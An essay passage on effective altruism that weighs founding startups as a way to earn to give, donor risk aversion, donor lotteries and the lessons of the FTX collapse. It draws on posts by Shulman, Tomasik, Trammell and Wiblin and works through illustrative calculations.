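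On 20 February 2012, the day after the poker post appeared, Kaufman added a long quotation from it to his October piece and recommended it, but he did not write that it had changed his plans. Years later he left Google for Wave, a startup building a mobile money service. In *Leaving Google, Joining Wave*, he estimated that his work there would do more than twice as much good as the donations he could make by staying, even with a 50% chance of failure. By then he also doubted the value of earning to give, because effective altruists had much more money available.

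The influence on 80,000 Hours is easier to document. In its 2013 case for entrepreneurship, 80,000 Hours used the same figures for founders' payouts as "Salary or startup?", repeated the point that risk should matter less to altruists, and recommended both of Shulman's posts on startups. It also said that a talk by the entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg had inspired many of the ideas in the piece. It added that founders learn a great deal even if their companies fail, so they lose less by trying.

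In the same year, critics on LessWrong argued that direct work usually does more good than earning to give. They reasoned that people who can earn $500,000 a year in finance are probably much more capable than the average charity worker, so a charity could not easily replace them. Such people can also see for themselves when a project is failing and move to another. This objection applies to earning to give whatever the risk involved. MacAskill accepted part of it, commenting that people put too much emphasis on earning to give as the best option and too little on its use as a baseline.

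By July 2014, 80,000 Hours thought that more people should try founding a technology company, though it would suit relatively few. It advised readers to test their potential by meeting founders and learning to program before committing themselves. It also cited research by the economists Levine and Rubinstein on Americans who start incorporated businesses of all kinds. These people earned about 18% more on average than they had as employees, but only 6% more at the median, so the typical gain was modest outside the small group with venture capital.

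Some effective altruists later thought the movement had been too cautious. *Earning to give should have focused more on entrepreneurship*, a 2022 post on the EA Forum, proposed that graduates without dependents save for a year or two in a well-paid job and then spend a year or two on startups. It argued that a greater focus on founding companies would have brought millions more to global health charities. One commenter recalled that, at the time, perhaps 1% of startups obtained venture capital, the first dozen or so startups by effective altruists and their friends had been false starts, and people in software or finance could earn a million dollars a year. Another doubted that many people would have followed advice to accept a 90% chance of failure.

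Estimates of the rewards had risen by then. In *Entrepreneurship ETG Might Be Better Than 80k Thought*, West (2022) redid Carey's 2014 calculation, which had put the average income of Y Combinator founders at $2.5 million a year. The latest valuations West could find totaled $561.5 billion for 3,951 companies, or about $142 million each. If a company has an average of 2.3 founders who together own 35% of it, each founder's share is worth nearly $22 million, or about $4.7 million a year over an average of 4.6 years.

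Readers pointed out that Y Combinator accepts about 2% of applicants, that five companies made up a quarter of the total, and that many valuations dated from the 2021 boom. Excluding those five companies would still leave about $3.5 million a year, so the other two objections matter more. West had warned that his figures included companies whose founders had not yet been able to sell. He replied that rejected applicants would not necessarily end up with nothing, because Y Combinator had rejected him and his returns were roughly similar anyway. He also passed on a suggestion to spend 6 to 12 months building a company good enough for a leading incubator, and to close it if none accepts it.

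On his figures, that is a good bet for a risk-neutral donor. A 2% chance of $22 million is worth $440,000, compared with the $120,000 Sam would give up by leaving Google for a year. If the true payout were a quarter as large, the attempt would be worth $110,000, less than he would give up. In newer data from Azevedo and colleagues, 88% of venture-backed founders received nothing, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

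In 2024, Ambitious Impact (AIM), a charity known for helping people start non-profits, announced Founding to Give, a programme to train founders who would donate. AIM would match co-founders, help them find an idea and cover their costs. In return, they would pledge at least half of their personal exit earnings above $1 million to effective charities. The pledge closely resembles Shulman's plan for Sam, who would give half of anything above $10 million, but AIM compared it to the Founders Pledge and the Giving Pledge and did not mention Shulman.

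AIM projected average donations of $1 million per founder per year, with a median of $130,000. The median looks far too high, because two-thirds of the venture-backed teams in Hall and Woodward's data received under $1 million, and a founder who received less than that would owe nothing. Readers were also sceptical of a projection that 40% of the companies would get into Y Combinator.

A second cohort began on 5 January 2026, with the threshold lowered to $900,000, according to the School for Moral Ambition's *Ambitious Impact*. It was the last, as AIM announced in June that it would concentrate on non-profits (Baas and T.K., 2026, *AIM's Founding to Give Program*). The program had selected 38 founders from more than 3,000 applications, and they launched 24 startups. Several went on to leading incubators, including Y Combinator. Startups usually take years to reach an exit, so it is too early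 to know what the 24 will yield for charity. Azevedo and colleagues found that 81% of venture-backed companies in their data paid their founding teams nothing. At that rate, only four or five of the 24 would pay their founders anything.

AIM still thinks that founding a company in order to donate is promising, but only for well-suited people who are building companies at the frontier of AI. It found that AI had made payoffs even more uneven and uncertain over the programme's two years. AIM thinks a better version of the programme would back hundreds of companies a year and aim entirely at large exits.

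80,000 Hours is now more cautious than it was in 2014. It lists founding a technology startup and quantitative trading as particularly high-earning paths, but describes both as very competitive. It also notes that most people who earn to give do so in standard professional jobs. It is unsure how far to recommend trying to become extremely rich, because rich people can be tempted to act unethically to protect their fortunes.

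## When donors should be cautious with money

Shulman's case for risky careers assumes that a donor's tenth donation does about as much good as the first. In "Salary or startup?", he wrote that this holds only while the donor's gifts are too small to use up the cause's most efficient opportunities. Most people who donate from a salary easily meet this condition, but a very successful founder may not. About half of all the money in Hall and Woodward's data went to founding teams that received over $100 million, so the condition is most likely to fail in the outcomes that make founding a company look attractive.

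### Room for more funding

A cause can absorb more money when its opportunities get worse slowly as money comes in. Tomasik (2013) thought altruists should be roughly risk-neutral when supporting large charities that can easily expand, and cautious when supporting small new ones. Vegan Outreach, a charity that hands out leaflets at schools, had a budget of about $1 million. Tomasik expected another few hundred thousand dollars to do nearly as much good per dollar as the existing budget, even though the charity would use the best schools and the most dedicated staff first. He thought the decline in good per dollar would matter little at a charity as large as Oxfam unless a donor was gambling for hundreds of millions.

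New charities are much more sensitive to swings in funding. The first donations determine whether the project starts, and the first few employees may be far better than anyone it could hire later. A new charity also takes time to grow, so a windfall of several million dollars may help it less than a steady income. If only a few people are willing to fund it, they should not gamble with the money. Caution matters less when there are many potential funders, because some of them will probably do well.

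A rich donor could fund hundreds of small charities at once, but somebody has to find them, and Tomasik had taken years to identify a few he considered exceptional. He guessed that $1 billion would be worth at most 300 to 500 times as much as $1 million, so he should not give up a guaranteed $1 million for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 billion. He would need odds of at least 1 in 500, and perhaps 1 in 300. This corresponds to a coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, of about 0.10 to 0.17, compared with 1 or more for personal spending.

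Estimates for global health suggest a somewhat faster decline. In 2021, staff at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy fitted a curve to projections by the charity evaluator GiveWell and got a γ of 0.375, which means that doubling the funding would reduce the value of the next dollar by 23%. *Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars, 2026) reports that GiveWell has since lowered its standard for grants from eight times its benchmark to six because more money is available. A grant that just meets the new standard does a quarter less good per dollar than one that just met the old standard. The decline could be much steeper in small fields.

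### Caution about money and caution about doing good

A donor can be risk-averse about money but risk-neutral about the good it does. Suppose a charity can vaccinate every child in a remote district for $100,000 and has no use for more. A donor can either give it $100,000 for certain or take an even chance of giving $300,000 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value in dollars, $150,000, but half the time no child gets a vaccine. A donor who wants to vaccinate as many children as possible on average should therefore choose the certain $100,000.

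Other people are cautious about how much good they do, and would rather save ten lives for certain than take a 50% chance of saving 30. Tomasik rejected this attitude, arguing that sparing ten animals from suffering is ten times as good as sparing one, even if the donor does not feel ten times as pleased.

### The example of 1,000 managers

The economist Philip Trammell also assumes that donors should do as much good as possible on average, but he argues in *Against much financial risk tolerance* (2023) that they should usually invest about as cautiously as other people. He cites Shulman's post as an early example of the opposing view, that donors should be almost risk-neutral because twice as much money can save roughly twice as many lives.

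Trammell imagines a billionaire who is saving for his own future spending and whose ideal portfolio is 60% stocks and 40% bonds. He divides $1 billion equally among 1,000 managers, and 999 of them choose this mix. The last manager should choose it too, even though she controls only 0.1% of his money and her losses might seem too small to affect him much. If she bought only stocks, they would crash at the same time as the other managers' stocks, when the billionaire was poorer and each remaining dollar mattered more to him.

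Donors to a cause are in a similar position if they all invest in the same markets. Tomasik cited a 28% fall in donations to Yale and a 38% fall in the stock market in 2008–2009. He also imagined a charity that relieves one unit of suffering for every dollar up to $100 million, and 0.9 units for every dollar after that. Suppose good and bad markets are equally likely, and the charity receives $110 million in a good one and $90 million in a bad one. A donor who keeps $1,000 in cash will relieve 900 units in the good market or 1,000 in the bad one, an average of 950. If she stakes the money on the market and loses it all in the bad case, she must end up with $2,111 in the good case to achieve the same average. If she stakes it on a coin flip, she needs only $2,000 from a win, because the coin flip is independent of the charity's other income.

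A small donor can nearly ignore the risk in the coin flip, which is idiosyncratic (specific to one venture), but not the risk in the market bet, which is systematic (shared by many donors). The difference in this example is only $111, and Tomasik thought altruists should still be much closer to risk-neutral than most investors.

Trammell gives systematic risk more weight. When the economy does well, governments and other donors have more to spend on malaria, and poor families may be better fed and so less likely to die of it. The cheapest remaining ways to save a life then cost more. He knows of no good estimate of how closely these costs follow the stock market, and he grants that the link is probably weaker for the world's poorest people than for the average investor.

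A small donor may still have reason to hold only stocks or only bonds, because she can best correct the overall balance by putting everything into whichever one other donors hold too little of. Trammell thinks effective altruists have leaned too far towards risk, so he favours bonds.

Some readers thought this was too cautious. One commenter argued that a donor can always help another family, whereas a person's own spending brings less and less benefit. The commenter added that opportunities to help poor countries depend little on stock prices. Trammell, who had already accepted that donors willing to switch causes can take more risk, replied that earlier writing had reflected the arguments for risk better than those against it. In another comment on *Against much financial risk tolerance*, a reader doubted that charitable returns fall faster than logarithmically but agreed with Trammell's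 general caution about investments.

### Why startups are a partial exception

Startups carry both kinds of risk. A startup can fail because customers dislike its product, whatever the economy is doing. But startups also tend to rise and fall with the stock market, and more sharply. Trammell notes that they typically boom when the market does slightly better than usual and are the first to go bust when it does slightly worse.

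Most founders would like to sell much of their stake and spread the money across other investments. Buyers are wary because the founder may know of hidden problems or may work less hard after selling. Founders therefore bear a lot of idiosyncratic risk, and startups must offer them a higher average payoff to make up for it. A small donor can benefit from this higher payoff and doesn't need to mind the idiosyncratic risk very much. Trammell accepts that such donors should be unusually willing to found or join startups, and notes that Shulman was discussing this case. His objection therefore leaves much of the argument about Sam, the Google engineer, intact.

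It has more effect on what Sam's fellow donors should do. Suppose a group of donors would ideally hold 60% stocks and 40% bonds, and that startups carry twice as much systematic risk as stocks. Holding 30% startups and 70% bonds would then give them the same market exposure. Because startups also offer extra returns for idiosyncratic risk, the group should hold somewhat more than 30% in startups. Donors without startups should offset the founders' risk by keeping all their money in bonds. But the bonds have to be safe. A commenter on *Against much financial risk tolerance* pointed out that the American Treasury market lost about 13% in 2022.

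Founders can also reduce the group's risk by choosing different companies. Tomasik imagined two altruists, each considering a startup with a 3% chance of paying them $10 million. If they join the same one, they have a 3% chance of making $20 million between them. If they join unrelated ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 5.9%. Their combined expected earnings are $600,000 either way, but separate startups are better if the second $10 million would do much less good than the first.

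Idiosyncratic risks cancel out only if a cause has many independent sources of money. Effective altruism had few in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and shares in Meta and Asana lost most of their value. Lewars sees a similar danger in 2026, because many donors hold their wealth in a single AI company. If AI valuations crashed, most of the movement's funding would fall at once, just when a dollar would be worth most. He advises these donors to diversify where they can, even though they might end up with less to give. An employee who can sell shares at a fair price does not need to bear the risk of a single company, unlike a founder who cannot find a buyer.

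### Donor lotteries

Shulman later considered the opposite possibility, that a large donation does more good per dollar than a small one. Someone giving $1,000 cannot sensibly spend hundreds of hours choosing a charity, or fund a new organisation's launch. In January 2014 he suggested that such donors could gamble in Las Vegas or on Wall Street, trading their donation for a 1 in n chance of giving n times as much. Taxes and fees would take some of the money, though he thought investments could keep these costs modest.

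In *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* (2016), Shulman proposed a cheaper method. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose holder recommends where the money should go. A small donor could pay $1,000 into a larger donor's fund for a 1 in 100 chance to direct $100,000 of it. Only the winner needs to research where to give, so the small donor's expected research effort falls by 99%. The EA Forum's *Donor lotteries* also considers this method generally more attractive than gambling or investing because it costs less.

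Shulman announced a trial in December 2016, using researcher Paul Christiano's fund. Eighteen people contributed a total of $45,650, in amounts from $100 to $5,050. On 15 January 2017, a public random number generator picked Tim Telleen-Lawton, who had put in $5,050 and so had an 11% chance of winning.

A lottery of this kind carries almost none of the danger that Trammell described. The draw determines who chooses the charities, but the total available to them stays the same, whereas a failed startup leaves them with nothing. An individual charity could still lose out, since one with a $50,000 budget would probably prefer a certain $10,000 to a 10% chance of $100,000. Shulman suggested that supporters of such a charity hold a lottery among themselves.

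Shulman also thought donors could become too large. In a companion post addressed to risk-neutral donors, he put the best size between $100,000 and $100 million, well short of a foundation with $10 billion. If returns are logarithmic, a foundation that expands a small field tenfold reduces the value of the next dollar there by 90%. Large foundations also have more to lose from controversy, and charities that depend on one may lose their independence. A small donor who trusts a foundation's judgement can still match the value of the foundation's last dollar by giving to one of its charities and asking the foundation to reduce its grant by the same amount. Shulman advised small donors who wanted to do better to enter a lottery and look for opportunities the foundations had missed.

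### $1 billion or a 10% chance of $15 billion

In April 2022, 80,000 Hours released an interview involving far larger sums with Sam Bankman-Fried, who had founded FTX and planned to give away nearly all his wealth. According to the episode description, people should take a certain $1 million for themselves over a 10% chance of $15 million, but should prefer a 10% chance of donating $15 billion to donating $1 billion for certain, because the gamble's expected value is $1.5 billion.

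In the interview, Bankman-Fried guessed that donors could spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good uses for it. The host, Robert Wiblin, said that altruists do not really face declining returns on the scale of one person's fortune, so they should want to be risk-neutral. His example was a bet with even odds of turning $10 billion into $20 billion or nothing. That bet has no expected gain, so any decline in the value of later dollars makes it a bad one.

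FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Six days later, 80,000 Hours added a note to the transcript withdrawing its endorsement of Bankman-Fried as a positive example. The journalist Matt Yglesias had criticised the reasoning in the episode description. In *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, Wiblin (2022) agreed and wrote that he had oversimplified his own view. A foundation with $15 billion would more than double the funding for the neglected problems Bankman-Fried cared about most, and might increase it fivefold. Its last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as its first. Wiblin therefore leaned towards a certain $1 billion over a 10% chance of $15 billion. He would still take a 10% chance of $15 million over a certain $1 million, since $15 million spread over several years would increase funding by less than 1%.

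The right choice depends on how much money the cause already has. Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of its funding does the same amount of good. If the cause has F billion dollars, the good done by each option is proportional to

- ln((F + 1) / F) for the certain $1 billion, and
- 0.1 × ln((F + 15) / F) for the gamble.

| Money the cause already has | Certain $1 billion | 10% chance of $15 billion | Better option |
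|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.182 | 0.139 | Certain sum |
| $10 billion | 0.095 | 0.092 | Certain sum, slightly |
| $20 billion | 0.049 | 0.056 | Gamble |
| $60 billion | 0.017 | 0.022 | Gamble |

The two options are equally good when the cause has about $11.5 billion. Wiblin's estimate of a twofold to fivefold increase implies existing funding of between $3.75 billion and $15 billion. The certain sum is better below $11.5 billion, which is most of that range.

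One reader replied that altruists should probably take the gamble. The reader estimated that refusing it would make sense only if an extra $15 billion reduced the value of the next dollar to about a third of its starting value. The threshold would be 43% with logarithmic returns and about 30% if the value fell in a straight line. The reader doubted that the value would fall that far in global health, where Open Philanthropy's standard for grants had changed little despite large changes in its wealth. The reader also put the movement's total funds at about $60 billion when the interview came out and $20 billion after the crash. Either figure would favour the gamble, but those funds had to cover every cause the movement supported. Wiblin accepted that there was a plausible case for both choices.

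Bankman-Fried was also willing to gamble with the amount of good in the world. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play it repeatedly, as long as the number of rounds was finite and the new worlds were real and separate. After ten rounds, the chance that anything survived would be about 1 in 840. Caution about the amount of good would be a reason to refuse this game, even though diminishing returns to money would not.

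The calculation for $1 billion and $15 billion assumes that a failed gamble leaves the cause no worse off. Wiblin pointed out that people build organisations and careers around the funding they expect, and that losing it can leave their work half-finished. Other donors may also have less to give at the same time, for example in a recession. If the cause has $20 billion, the gamble stops being the better option once each failure also costs the cause about $160 million, less than 1% of its funds.

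Outsiders can also lose money, because bankruptcy limits a founder's losses and passes the rest on to customers and lenders. Wiblin wrote that, if the news reports were right, FTX's risk-taking was "not just a coin flip that came up tails" but immoral, because it misused other people's money. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. 80,000 Hours now attaches a condition to earning to give: donors must believe their job is morally neutral or positive. This excludes knowingly making money this way, however much would go to charity.
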